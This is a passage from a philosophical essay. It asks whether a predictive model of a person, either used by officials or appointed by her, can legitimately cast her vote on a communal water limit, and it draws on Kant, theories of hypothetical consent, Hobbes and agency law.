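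In her reply, *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, Kleingeld (2023) welcomes Rawls as an ally. She still thinks the usual reading was standard, despite one exception in lectures to students, because scholars had been asserting it without feeling any need to argue for it. She adds that their question did not require a full account of moral obligation. She also finds differences between Rawls's reading and theirs. Rawls gave little weight to the claim that the Moral Law is a basic principle of reason, and he sometimes described being a legislator and being a subject as separate points of view, whereas she thinks Kant's idea was meant to unite them.

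Bernstein does not dispute the central claim about Kant's text, and she agrees that no individual's decision makes the Moral Law binding. The disagreement is mainly about who made this point first and how much explanation it needs.

### Shared reason or her own act

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to use Kant to show that a model can give Ana a law.

If a law counts as self-given because it comes from reason, which all rational beings share, then an accurate model of Ana has no special standing to legislate. Bernstein quotes the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who says we should think of the moral law as made by the pure concept of our rational will, not by our "fallible, corrupt actual wills." The model reproduces Ana's actual will, including her impatience and her fondness for one of the neighbours. A model of anyone else who reasons well would do just as well, and so would a stranger.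 Ana's neighbour can work out that pumping water at night is wrong without consulting Ana or her model, and if the model reaches the same answer, it does not do so on her behalf.

Now suppose the law has to come from something Ana does. The model's act is then the wrong one, because it is separate from the vote she would have cast, even though the content is the same. If she had voted, her neighbours could have praised or blamed her for it, and she could have changed her mind until the last moment. Instead, a machine produced an output. In COPY, someone might argue that the duplicate is Ana and that its act is therefore hers, but that would be an argument about personal identity, and Kant's account of law would not support it.

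### Is there a way between them?

Schaab suggests that the gap between shared reason and self-rule may be smaller than it looks if the moral law is a constitutive principle of willing, as Korsgaard and Reath believe. A constitutive principle of an activity is one that a person must at least try to follow to be doing that activity at all. Korsgaard's example is building a house. Someone who leaves holes in the roof is building a house badly, but someone who isn't trying to make a shelter from the weather isn't building a house. On this view, anyone who wills anything is already trying to follow the moral law, so it is her own standard even though she never enacted it.

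This explains why the law is not alien to Ana, but it is no more hers than anyone else's. If a full simulation of her could will things, the law would be the simulation's own for the same reason that it is Ana's. That is no reason to treat what the simulation wills as what Ana wills. The principle also does not settle the choice between 380 and 400 litres.

O'Shea draws a different account from an older tradition that includes Christian Wolff, a German philosopher of the generation before Kant. Wolff thought that nature gives us certain duties whether we like it or not, and that a reasonable person who understands this is a law to himself and needs nobody to command him. For O'Shea, people make a valid law their own when they grasp the reasons for it and bring their feelings and character into line with it. The law's authority comes from reasons that everyone can share, but each person has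 to accept it herself.

This position escapes the dilemma, but it doesn't help the case for the model's vote. Even if the model understands why the households need a limit, that doesn't bring Ana any closer to understanding it. In FORECAST, she could study the limit after she hears about it and come to see it as her own, but she could do that however the seventh vote was cast. O'Shea is also describing laws that already have authority, and the dispute is about whether the model's vote gave the limit any.

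A model of a person has a larger role in the view O'Shea calls Humean constructivism. Sharon Street, its main defender in his account, denies that there are values every rational agent must share. What a person has reason to do depends on her own judgements, and her existing judgements limit what she can consistently judge next. If Ana already believes that everyone should cut back in a drought and that she is no exception, a model of her could reveal that she is committed to the limit, which a stranger who reasoned well might not know. But she would already have given herself that law. If her earlier judgements left the question open, there would be no law to reveal until she decided. Kant would not accept Street's view, because it makes all values relative to the people who hold them.

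### What a people could agree to

Kant's political writings deal with laws that somebody has to choose, like the water limit. While he was writing the *Groundwork* in 1784, he was also lecturing on political theory, and a student's transcript of the lectures survives. Kleingeld uses the lectures to explain Kant's idea of autonomy, and she finds the same political views in his notes and in his essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, also from 1784.

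Kant taught that we should regard the state as resting on a contract among all its people, although nobody ever had to sign one. Rulers use the idea of this contract to test their laws, and a law is just if the whole people could have given it to themselves. A law that taxes merchants but exempts the ruler's favourites fails the test because it is not really general. Kant said that even an unelected despot's laws can be just. The despot only has to work out whether the people could make the law, not whether they would.

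Kant kept this test in the essay usually known as *Theory and Practice* (1793). A law that gave one class of subjects the hereditary privilege of ruling would be unjust because a whole people could not possibly agree to it. But if a people could possibly agree to a law, he says, we must regard it as just, even if they would probably refuse if asked now.

A model of Ana contributes very little to this test, because applying it means examining the law, not the voters. The law may pass even if the model predicts that she would reject it, and it may fail even if the model predicts that she would accept it, since people sometimes agree out of fear or habit to laws that treat them as inferiors. The limit in FORECAST applies to every household, so it may well be just by Kant's standard, but that does not mean Ana helped make it. Kant's despot can also make just laws without his subjects having made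 them.

In a footnote to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant defines a person's rightful freedom as the right to obey only those external laws to which she could have given her consent. Some translators write "have been able to give" instead of "could have given". "Could have given" applies the 1793 test to one person, and FORECAST can pass it. "Have been able to give" might mean that she must have had a chance to consent, and the officials never gave Ana one. The phrase alone can't settle which he meant, but the 1793 essay favours the weaker reading, which requires only that she could have consented.

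### Laws to which a citizen has consented

The *Metaphysics of Morals* sounds much more demanding. In section 46, Kant says that a citizen has the freedom to obey no law except one he has consented to. He argues that it is always possible to wrong someone else when making decisions about him, but nobody wrongs himself by what he decides about himself. He concludes that only the united will of all, in which each decides the same thing for everyone, can make laws.

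This argument counts against FORECAST however accurate the model is. The model is making a decision about Ana, and in Kant's argument her own consent protects her, not the quality of the decision.

Kant did not apply this standard to everyone. In the same section, he denied the vote to women, servants, apprentices and others, whom he called passive citizens. They had to obey laws they had no part in making. He asked only that these laws be consistent with their freedom and equality, and that people be able to work their way up to active citizenship. That is close to the weaker standard of possible consent. Reading the strong wording of 1797 back into the *Groundwork* would also be risky, since Kleingeld says that Kant's political theory changed profoundly after 1784 and that he seems to have dropped the principle of autonomy in the 1790s.

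Unlike Rousseau, Kant defended representation. He writes in *Perpetual Peace* that a government without representation is not a proper form of government, because the same person could both make the laws and carry them out. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that every true republic is a representative system in which the united citizens act through their deputies. If he meant this to be consistent with section 46, a citizen can consent to a law through a deputy without voting on it herself.

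This gives MANDATE a better chance than FORECAST, since Ana did appoint the model. But Kant's deputies act for the citizens as a body, and his defence of them does not depend on their predicting how any one citizen would vote. In 1784, he had allowed even an unelected ruler to represent the people, provided that the ruler gave only laws they could have given themselves. By the standard of 1797, a perfect predictor that officials switched on without asking Ana could not act in her name, though an elected deputy who had never heard of her could.

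## Is a law yours because you would have chosen it?

In FORECAST, the officials entered the model's yes as Ana's vote and told her about the law afterwards. They can truthfully say that she would have agreed if asked, but not that she agreed. This is hypothetical consent, which a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Kant's test was whether a whole people could possibly agree to a law. The officials know what Ana herself would have said, which is more specific.

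### A contract nobody made

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". An actual contract is a reason to hold people to its terms beyond their reasons for signing, so someone who misjudged her interests when she signed may still have to keep the bargain. A contract she would have signed but didn't adds no such reason.

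Two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, he would surely have accepted a rule that such hands be thrown in. For Dworkin, the fact that he would have agreed only draws attention to how fair and sensible the rule is, and if the player could show that it was unfair, he would have nothing left to answer. Similarly, if a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

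Dworkin allowed an exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion. He "has lost nothing by not being consulted", Dworkin said, because he would have agreed at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted.

The officials could claim this exception, since the model gives the answer Ana would have given at the time of the vote, but the limit stays in force after the vote. Suppose she learns by August that it will kill her orchard. If she had voted yes, her neighbours could hold her to it, just as a buyer could hold the owner to a sale he had made on Monday. Because she never voted, she is more like the owner who never sold his painting. The officials could also have asked Ana, unlike the doctor, who had no way to ask his patient.

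### Will and reasons

Consent can permit others to do something to me, and it can put me under an obligation. A patient who consents to surgery only permits it, since she may still change her mind. Jeremy Waldron, in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism* (1987), argues that hypothetical consent can help make an act permissible but cannot create an obligation. A promise that someone would have made but didn't adds nothing to what she owes.

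Hypothetical consent does not always give permission. Nobody may use an unconscious man as a punching bag, or put his sleeping face in an advertisement for sleeping pills, just because he would have agreed to it. Waldron thinks this would still be less wrong than doing the same to someone who would have refused. By that standard, the officials have wronged Ana less than if the model's output had been no and they had recorded a yes, but she has no duty to obey based on consent.

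Waldron also separates two kinds of theory about what makes a state legitimate. Some appeal to the will of its citizens, and Rousseau's is close to a pure case because he demands that the people actually vote. Others, such as Kant's and Rawls's, appeal to citizens' reasons. Waldron argues that when we ask what people would accept instead of what they do accept, our attention moves from their will to their reasons.

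This fits Rawls better than it fits FORECAST. Rawls's imaginary choosers show us reasons that anybody might have, but Ana's model reproduces her actual will, whims included, so its yes doesn't show whether the limit is good. *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens* (Prendergast 2023) describes the philosopher Fabienne Peter's classification, which counts theories of hypothetical consent as will-based, along with theories of actual consent. The model's answer is about Ana's will, but it shows how she would have used it, and Waldron's voluntarist requires that she actually use it.

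### The Transitivity Argument

The fullest recent treatment of these problems is Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), which begins with two suspicions about hypothetical consent. One is Dworkin's, which Enoch explains by saying that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Similarly, water that would have been there under other conditions does not relieve thirst.

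The other suspicion is that hypothetical consent drops out of the explanation. Whatever would have led a person to consent seems to do all the justifying. Enoch turns this into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. For an unconscious patient who would have agreed to a blood transfusion, it runs as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
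3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of those underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch finds the premises hard to reject. It would be odd to deny premise 2 by claiming that nothing explains why the patient would consent, since we ask what she would say if she were conscious because she could then respond to her reasons. Denying premise 3 needs some independent motive. The phrase "in virtue of" might change its meaning during the argument if the patient's fear would cause her to consent without being a good reason for the treatment. Enoch sets this possibility aside for most of his discussion because in other cases the reasons are good ones. For example, a citizen who would accept the state's authority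 if he were rational presumably has good reasons to accept it.

He instead accepts 4 and denies that 5 follows. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process requires a soluble substance, and any of those structures would do, then solubility explains the process better than the particular structure does, even though the substance is soluble because of its structure. Similarly, the patient might agree to the transfusion because she fears death, obeys doctors, loves life or feels a duty to her family. If the doctor may proceed whenever she would agree, and only then, her hypothetical consent is what matters, whatever her motive.

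This reply only blocks the argument, as Enoch says, and a defender of hypothetical consent still has to show that such consent matters in a particular case. The reply also works less well when the condition is "if she had been rational", because then we may already be asking about her reasons. The officials in FORECAST avoid that difficulty because they asked what Ana would say as she is, and they would have accepted a yes given for any motive.

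### The Christian Scientist and the fear of needles

To find out why hypothetical consent might matter, Enoch compares five patients who need a transfusion. The Conscious Christian Scientist refuses it because of her religion, and the Conscious Anxious Patient refuses it because he is afraid of needles. Each has an unconscious counterpart who would have refused for the same reason. The fifth, the Unconscious Patient, would happily have agreed.

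Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the Unconscious Patient and the Unconscious Anxious Patient. He is unsure about the other cases, but confident that treating either Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the corresponding anxious patient. Both kinds of patient would have refused, so what they would have said does not explain the difference. What they would have said if they were rational does not explain it either, since we can suppose that a rational version of each would drop the objection. Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be quite happy about the transfusion afterwards.

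Enoch's explanation draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their own desires. The anxious patient does not want the needle, but he may also wish to be rid of his fear and its control over him. The Christian Scientist wants to have her objection and to act on it. She endorses it, in Frankfurt's sense, and sees it as part of who she is. Enoch describes treating her against it as an assault on her self. The doctor's main problem disappears when the anxious patient faints, but not when the Christian Scientist does.

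The doctor can respect the patient's refusal without seeing any truth in Christian Science. The doctor's reason is that the commitment is deeply the patient's own, so the same reason would apply if another religion had led her to refuse. In practice, then, Enoch's answer to the Transitivity Argument means that very different commitments can call for the same respect.

The same reasoning raises a difficulty for predictive models, because a model can predict a person's choices accurately without capturing her commitments. Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as devout as any other but would give in and ask for the transfusion if he were conscious and facing death. His hypothetical choice conflicts with his deep commitments, and Enoch admits that he does not know which should prevail, though he suspects that both matter. Suppose that Ana is deeply opposed to metering water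 but would have voted yes because she could not face another quarrel. An accurate model of her votes yes, and the resulting law goes against what she cares about most.

### The salt at dinner

Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. He explains that he knows the risks, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy because he should have the last say about what he eats, even though salt has no place among his deep commitments.

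He concludes that the word "autonomy" covers two concerns. One is non-alienation, or whether a person's life fits her deep commitments. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, adds that this does not depend on whether she feels alienated. The other, which he calls sovereignty, is whether she has the last word on matters that are hers to decide. Calling it personal sovereignty distinguishes it from Rousseau's Sovereign. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. When a friend stops a weak-willed person from breaking her own resolution, her life may fit her commitments better, although she has lost the last word.

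Actual consent can serve both non-alienation and personal sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation, because treating a person as she would have agreed to be treated can be a way of respecting her commitments. But it cannot serve personal sovereignty, because if the salt is Enoch's to decide about and he has decided, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Sex is his clearest example, since after a refusal, the fact that the person would have agreed in other circumstances does not make it permissible.

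Enoch thinks we care about both concerns in politics, and especially about who gets to decide. He grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments counts in favour of a political arrangement. But a dictator who governs in line with those commitments, while giving the governed no say, is still a dictator. He therefore calls accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

Enoch's argument does not depend on Kant. In the later paper he says it is not clear to him what it means to be subject only to laws one legislates oneself, and he sees no conflict between writing one's own life story and being subject to moral laws one did not make. But the households decide the water limit, unlike those moral laws, so it is reasonable to ask whether Ana had a say in it.

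### Unreachable, silent, or saying no

Suppose Ana is at sea and can't be reached, and the water supply will run out this week. This is close to the case of the unconscious patient, where Enoch thinks personal sovereignty no longer matters in the same way. Her neighbours should do what fits her commitments, and the model may be the best guide they have. That might justify limiting her household's water until she returns, but it would not show that she has voted. Any decision that can wait should wait for her.

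If she is at home and silent only because nobody knocked on her door, the officials have much less excuse. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Ana may feel the same about her vote. An accurate model could predict both her yes and her anger at not being asked, if the officials thought to check for both.

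Finally, suppose that Ana says no. If she refuses before the count, that is her decision, and the model's yes has no more weight than Enoch's opinion of salt on some other evening. If she refuses after the law has passed, the officials may be right that the limit suits her and that she would have voted for it. Enoch discusses a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is not one. He says we might correct it out of loyalty to her deeper commitments, but we could not claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

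Enoch's salt affects mainly Enoch, while Ana's water comes from a source that six other households use, so it is doubtful that she should have the last say about how much she takes. Her neighbours might be entitled to restrict her for the sake of fairness, even if she disagrees. But the voting rule did give her the last say about her own vote, and the officials took that from her.

### What do defenders of hypothetical consent claim?

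Some philosophers still defend hypothetical consent in politics. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that it cannot create a debt. If a man weeds her garden uninvited, she does not owe him $25 just because she would have agreed to that price. She argues that critics have mistaken the purpose of such theories, which is to justify political principles. Whether people have to obey a principle and whether the state may force them to are separate questions. Canada's government may be legitimate, for example, without an American at home owing it obedience.

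On Stark's account, a principle is justified if suitably idealized people would choose it, because actual people then have a reason to follow it willingly. Their obligation to follow it needs a separate explanation. Rawls, for example, relied on a natural duty to support just institutions. Stark also does not think that hypothetical consent makes obedience voluntary. If doctors operate on a woman against her will, she has not had surgery voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it. Stark calls such theories "nonvoluntaristic", so her claim is about justification, not authorship. Her theory also concerns principles more general than laws, so somebody would still have to choose the number of litres.

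Enoch attributes to the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill the related thought that perhaps we should not regard hypothetical consent as a substitute for actual consent. If so, hypothetical consent was never meant to replace Ana's vote.

Estlund makes a bolder proposal, which he calls normative consent. Consent sometimes fails to count, and he argues that a refusal can fail to count too. If a person has a moral duty to consent to an authority and wrongly refuses, her refusal is null. *Normative consent and authority* explains that she is then under the authority just as if she had not refused, which normally means as if she had consented. The chapter also covers cases in which nobody has asked for her consent, which is nearer to Ana's situation.

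A model of Ana is irrelevant to Estlund's theory, which concerns what she ought to accept rather than what she would accept. If she had a duty to accept a water council's authority, she would be under that authority even if a model accurately predicted her refusal. The theory therefore explains how a person could be under an authority that she rejects, but not how she could have made the law herself. It also depends on showing that people have a duty to consent. Enoch thinks it especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, since whatever gives people that duty may justify the authority directly. Edmundson (2011) grants that consent has special powers in everyday dealings, but argues that consent theories cannot draw on enough of these powers to establish a duty to obey the state.

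The position closest to authorship is in Carl Fox's doctoral thesis, *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (2014). Fox explains obligation by what a person loses when she undermines her practical identity, in Korsgaard's sense. Hypothetical consent extends this identity outwards from her core principles. Showing Ana that she would consent to the limit invites her to think less of herself if she breaks it. Fox does not claim that she commands herself, but he thinks she can police her own commitments.

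Fox's view could give the model's answer a use. Ana might look at why it voted yes, recognise her own principles, and conclude that she would be letting herself down by pumping extra water. But she would have to accept the invitation, and Fox holds that people's commitment to their identities should be voluntary. The officials counted the vote without inviting her to do anything.

### Does it matter that the model has run?

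These writers discuss choices that nobody made. In FORECAST, however, officials ran a program, and its answer decided whether the law passed. Perhaps this is no longer merely hypothetical consent.

One view is that running the model only improved the officials' evidence. It was already true that Ana would say yes, and the program helped them find that out. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent can be useful as evidence. Someone who asks "What would Jesus do?" may only be treating the answer as a sign that an action is right, and need not believe that it is right because Jesus would do it. An accurate model would be a better sign of the same sort. And if every run were an act of consent, the officials could collect a hundred consents from Ana by running the program a hundred times.

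On the other view, the model's output is an event that needs its own account. Enoch points out that hypothetical consent cannot cause anything, because it is not actual, although people's belief in it can. The model's yes, however, happened at a particular time, somebody could have tampered with it, and the law would have failed without it. It might not even be evidence about Ana. The example assumes a definite answer to how she would have voted, but a real person may be so evenly divided that there is none. The program would then be settling the question instead of reporting her answer. If the program was a full simulation that did some choosing itself, the question of whose choice it was concerns copies of people, not hypothetical consent.

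For a model that only predicts, the evidence view seems right about Ana's part in the law. Running the program did not make her do anything more, so it cannot have given her the final say. The other view is right that an event took place, but that event counts against the officials. If they had not used the prediction, Ana would still have had her vote. By counting the prediction as her vote, they used a power to vote in her name. Ana could have given them that power, but they never asked her.

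## Can you make a model your legislator by appointing it?

In MANDATE, Ana appointed the model to vote for her but gave it no instructions about water. When the limit came up, the model voted yes. Her neighbours can point to something she did, which the officials in FORECAST could not. People who appoint lawyers and brokers have to honour the agreements those agents make for them, but it is less clear that an appointment can make someone the author of a law.

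### Author and actor

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that you can make someone your legislator by appointing them. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he took his terms from the theatre. An actor speaks and acts in somebody else's name. If the other person "owns" the actor's words and actions, that person is their author, and the actor has authority, which is a right to act that comes from the author. An agreement the actor makes within that authority binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself".

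Hobbes does not require the actor to resemble the author. A lawyer who is nothing like his client still binds the client to the settlement he signs. On this account, if Ana had appointed a neighbour instead, the vote would have been hers in the same way.

The author owns only what she commissioned. Anyone who deals with an actor without checking the actor's authority does so at their own risk, and if the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds only the actor. The officials in FORECAST used a model that Ana had never commissioned, so by Hobbes's rule the vote would be theirs and would put her under no obligation.

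However, people can give authority "without stint", and Hobbes thought the subjects of a state give their ruler this kind of authority. He concluded that a subject who accuses the ruler of injustice accuses himself. On this view, if the ruler burns down a man's house, the man is the author of the fire. Hobbes's "author" is therefore someone who must answer for an act as if it were hers, whether or not she chose it. Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, describes Hobbes's idea as a transfer of attribution from one agent to another.

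### What makes someone an agent in law?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, says that agency arises when one person (the principal) shows that she wants another (the agent) to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. The agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wishes him to act as he does.

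So an agent can make a reasonable mistake about Ana's wishes and still have authority, which a stranger lacks however well he knows them. But knowing her wishes can limit an agent's authority. If he can see that she would want to vote no, he has no actual authority to vote yes. His authority also ends when he should conclude from the circumstances that she would no longer agree to his acting for her. A good enough model of Ana might predict that she was about to dismiss it, and it would then have to stop voting.

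Ana can revoke the appointment by telling the agent, even if she agreed not to. But if she has told her neighbours that the model votes for her, they may be entitled to rely on it until they have reason to think otherwise. Lawyers call this apparent or ostensible authority.

The agent's authority also ends once he learns that the principal has died. A model could go on answering as Ana would have for years after her death, but it could not vote on her behalf. Its authority would normally also end if she permanently lost the capacity to make decisions, unless she had arranged otherwise in writing.

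Some acts cannot be delegated, and an assembly could make voting one of them, as Rousseau would have wished. Conversely, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that courts recognise, in narrow circumstances, an agency of necessity that does not depend on the principal's consent. This might cover someone who protects Ana's property while she is at sea, but not the officials in FORECAST.

### Approving a vote afterwards

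Suppose Ana hears about the vote in FORECAST and says, "I'll stand by it." Lawyers call this ratification. DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal who ratifies an unauthorized act is bound as if the agent had acted with authority.

Ratification requires more knowledge than appointment does. A principal can authorize an agent in advance to do almost anything on her behalf, without knowing which deals he will make. To ratify, she must know all the material facts and approve a specific act. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, similarly requires a "conscious and affirmative decision". If Ana said she was happy with whatever the officials had done, she would not have ratified the limit.

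DeMott describes a man whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. He recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court held that this was not clear without more facts. Similarly, Ana benefits from the limit because her neighbours' restraint has left more water in the shared source. But she does not obviously ratify the limit by drinking there, because she was entitled to do so anyway.

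Ratification can be unfair to others. Ana could wait to see whether it rained, then approve the limit only if the drought continued, while her neighbours cut their use without knowing whether the law would stand. DeMott compares this to holding an option and explains that the rules have to protect the other parties as well as the principal's freedom to decide.

### What if the agent is software?

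Kleinberger (2011) says in a textbook chapter that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Powell (2020) explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that principals and agents must both be persons, and that the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Agency by definition also requires the agent to agree, and a program that predicts votes cannot do that in any ordinary sense.

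In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reach a similar view of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. They argue that these agents are fundamentally software, and that agency law is more useful as a list of harms to avoid than as a set of rules to apply to them directly.

If the model is Ana's instrument, her neighbours could argue that its vote is hers just as a letter she types is hers, but she decides what she writes in her letters. Desai and Riedl mention the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer. The airline was liable for the software's mistake, which seems fair to the passenger, but nobody there had decided on that price. Similarly, it may be fair to hold Ana to the output of a program she used, even though she did not decide what it would be.

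Treating the model as a tool also does not guarantee that Ana controls it. According to the Restatement's commentary, quoted in the 2025 draft of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a principal must remain able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and revoke the agent's authority. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may fail when AI agents make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed. Ana could easily monitor one vote about water. If she handed hundreds of votes a week to one of the systems now offered as political proxies, she might keep the right to revoke its authority but have little practical ability to use it.

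### Likeness and mandate

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished standing for people from acting for them. A portrait stands for its subject by resembling her, and some people want a parliament to resemble the population in the same way. A lawyer acts for a client. Pitkin thought that resemblance could supply information about people but could not explain how anyone acts in their name. She also thought Hobbes's account was incomplete, because he explains how a representative gets the right to act but says almost nothing about how the representative should use it.

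An accurate model of Ana resembles her, at least in its answers, and a mandate gives it the right to act for her. She could have an accurate model without giving it a mandate, or give a mandate to an inaccurate one. The table shows what follows if the model votes yes.

| | Ana appointed the model | Nobody appointed the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate: Ana would have voted yes** | MANDATE. Her neighbours can hold her to the vote, and it matches what she would have done. | FORECAST. The vote matches what she would have done, but nobody had the right to cast it for her. |
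| **Mistaken: Ana would have voted no** | If the vote was within the mandate, her neighbours can still hold her to it. | The officials misjudged what she wanted and had no right to vote for her in any case. |

The bottom-left case is familiar from ordinary life. A buyer who lets a friend choose what to bid on at an auction may have to pay for a vase she dislikes. If Ana's model made a mistake, her neighbours would have the same sort of claim on her as the seller has on the buyer, based entirely on her having appointed the model.

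She might try to connect the two by telling the model to vote for her only as she would have voted. A mistaken vote would then exceed the authority she gave it, and Hobbes would say it did not bind her. But her neighbours could not tell a valid vote from an invalid one without asking her, which is what the appointment was meant to avoid. They could reasonably insist that she either accept the model's mistakes or vote herself.

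### Can Ana hand over the duty to decide?

Wolff accepts instructed proxies but not representatives who use their own judgement, because he thinks that anyone who can choose and reason has a duty to work out what she ought to do, and that she can't transfer this duty. If she simply obeys someone else, she neglects the duty and forfeits her autonomy, but she is still responsible for what she does. Wolff thinks people can forfeit autonomy on one subject or for a limited time, and that this can be reasonable, as when a patient commits himself to whatever his doctor prescribes. By appointing the model, Ana would forfeit her autonomy in this limited way.

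Her neighbours might reply that she promised to abide by the model's votes. Wolff, writing about majority rule, accepts that a promise like this can bind the person who makes it but denies that it leaves them autonomous. If citizens have to obey the majority only because they promised to, he argues, their democracy is "no more than voluntary slavery", since they could equally have promised to obey a king or a dictator picked daily by lot. Ana's promise would likewise have bound her to a model that voted at random. Her promise may explain why she has to keep to the limit, but not why the limit is her own law.

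A personal model would solve one problem that Wolff finds in elections. He imagines a campaign about four issues, with three, four, two and three options. There are 72 possible combinations of views, so most voters will not find a candidate who agrees with them on everything. An accurate model would give each voter a representative that matched their views on all four issues. But Wolff also requires people to join in making the law, and Ana still would not have done so.

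Wolff proposed attaching a voting machine to every television, so that people could watch debates all week and vote on Friday. Each machine would record thumbprints to prevent anyone from voting twice. The machines would send in decisions that people had already made.

Wolff's citizen who voted for arbitration better supports the case for the model. He remains autonomous even under rulings he dislikes because the principles behind them came from his own will. Ana could say that she also chose a principle, that the model should vote as she would. But arbitration principles already give some guidance on how to settle a dispute, whereas hers only refers to a judgement she has not made yet. If she had told the model to accept any limit that treated the households equally and left enough water for her orchard, its vote would be much more like one of the arbitration board's rulings.

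### Could the appointment be permanent?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice would give up all future use of that liberty. Mill thought that the principle of freedom could not require that a person be "free not to be free".

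Giving away one's votes for life is much less drastic than slavery, since Ana would still run her farm and choose her friends. But she would be using her power to make laws once in order never to use it again. A permanent appointment would also conflict with the model's accuracy. Suppose that after ten years Ana wants her vote back. An accurate model would predict this, but a permanent mandate would require it to keep voting, so it would follow her will on every question except whether it should vote.

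But people sometimes have good reasons to limit their own later choices. Elijah discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a man asks a friend to hide the key to his liquor cabinet. That evening he wants a drink, and the friend refuses to hand over the key. Pettit thinks the man is no less free, because the friend carries out the man's own longer-term will, on terms the man set. Similarly, Ana might know that she loses her temper at the August meetings and tell the model to vote for her that month whatever she says at the time.

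This is a good reply to anyone who thinks binding oneself is always a loss of freedom, but it does not justify a permanent appointment. The man set up the arrangement for a purpose of his own, and Ana would get her vote back in September. If the friend kept the key for good, even after the man had calmly decided he wanted it back, it would be hard to say he was still carrying out the man's will.

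American agency law sets a stricter standard than Pettit does. A principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, so Ana's model would lose its authority as soon as she objected in August. The Restatement makes exceptions for powers given as security, such as one that protects a lender, and for certain proxies to vote company shares. A power given as security protects its holder or a third party, whereas Ana's arrangement only holds her to her own earlier wishes.

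### How much does she have to know?

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that people cannot authorize a decision unless they know enough about it. He imagines an AI lawmaker called Landru, which studies the whole population's views and produces better laws than politicians do. The public votes in a referendum to let Landru make every law from then on. Slater thinks the people would lose something important even if they liked all the laws, because they would no longer be authorizing them.

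Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without being asked. The employer could reasonably feel wronged, even if she was going to order it anyway. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, she would have no complaint, but Slater thinks she might still feel that something was missing because she had not made the decision herself. The difference between these two cases is close to the difference between FORECAST and MANDATE.

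Slater draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn, for whom autonomy involves deciding what is valuable and being responsible for how one's life goes. Since autonomy is about a whole life, Slater concludes that the public must have a regular say, not just a single referendum. People also can't be responsible for choices they know nothing about, so someone must be able to explain the reasons for each policy, though not every citizen has to understand the details. He therefore thinks a public could not authorize the decisions of a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can follow.

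His requirement seems too strict for appointing an agent. We often hire lawyers because they know things we don't, and as DeMott explains, a principal can give an agent general authority without knowing the terms of each deal. Ana's appointment seems valid if she understood what the model was, which votes it would cast and roughly how often it made mistakes. But Slater's argument is about when people can claim a decision as their own, and here he seems right. If Ana has never heard of the 400-litre limit, she can explain why she trusted the model but not why she chose 400.

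Knowing how the model works may not help her. If it is a statistical predictor, it may have voted yes because people with her voting record usually support limits, but their support is not a reason to have a limit. She would still need to look at the water supply and decide whether the limit is sensible.

### The law or the arrangement?

A defender of the mandate can say that Ana is still in control because she can dismiss the model whenever she likes. Elijah explains that Pettit distinguishes three kinds of control, using the example of a rider and a horse. The rider has active control if she steers, virtual control if she lets the horse choose its way but would step in if it left her planned route, and reserve control if she has no plan but could take over if she changed her mind. If Ana checks how the model intends to vote and overrules it when she disagrees, she has virtual control. If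 she never checks, she has at most reserve control.

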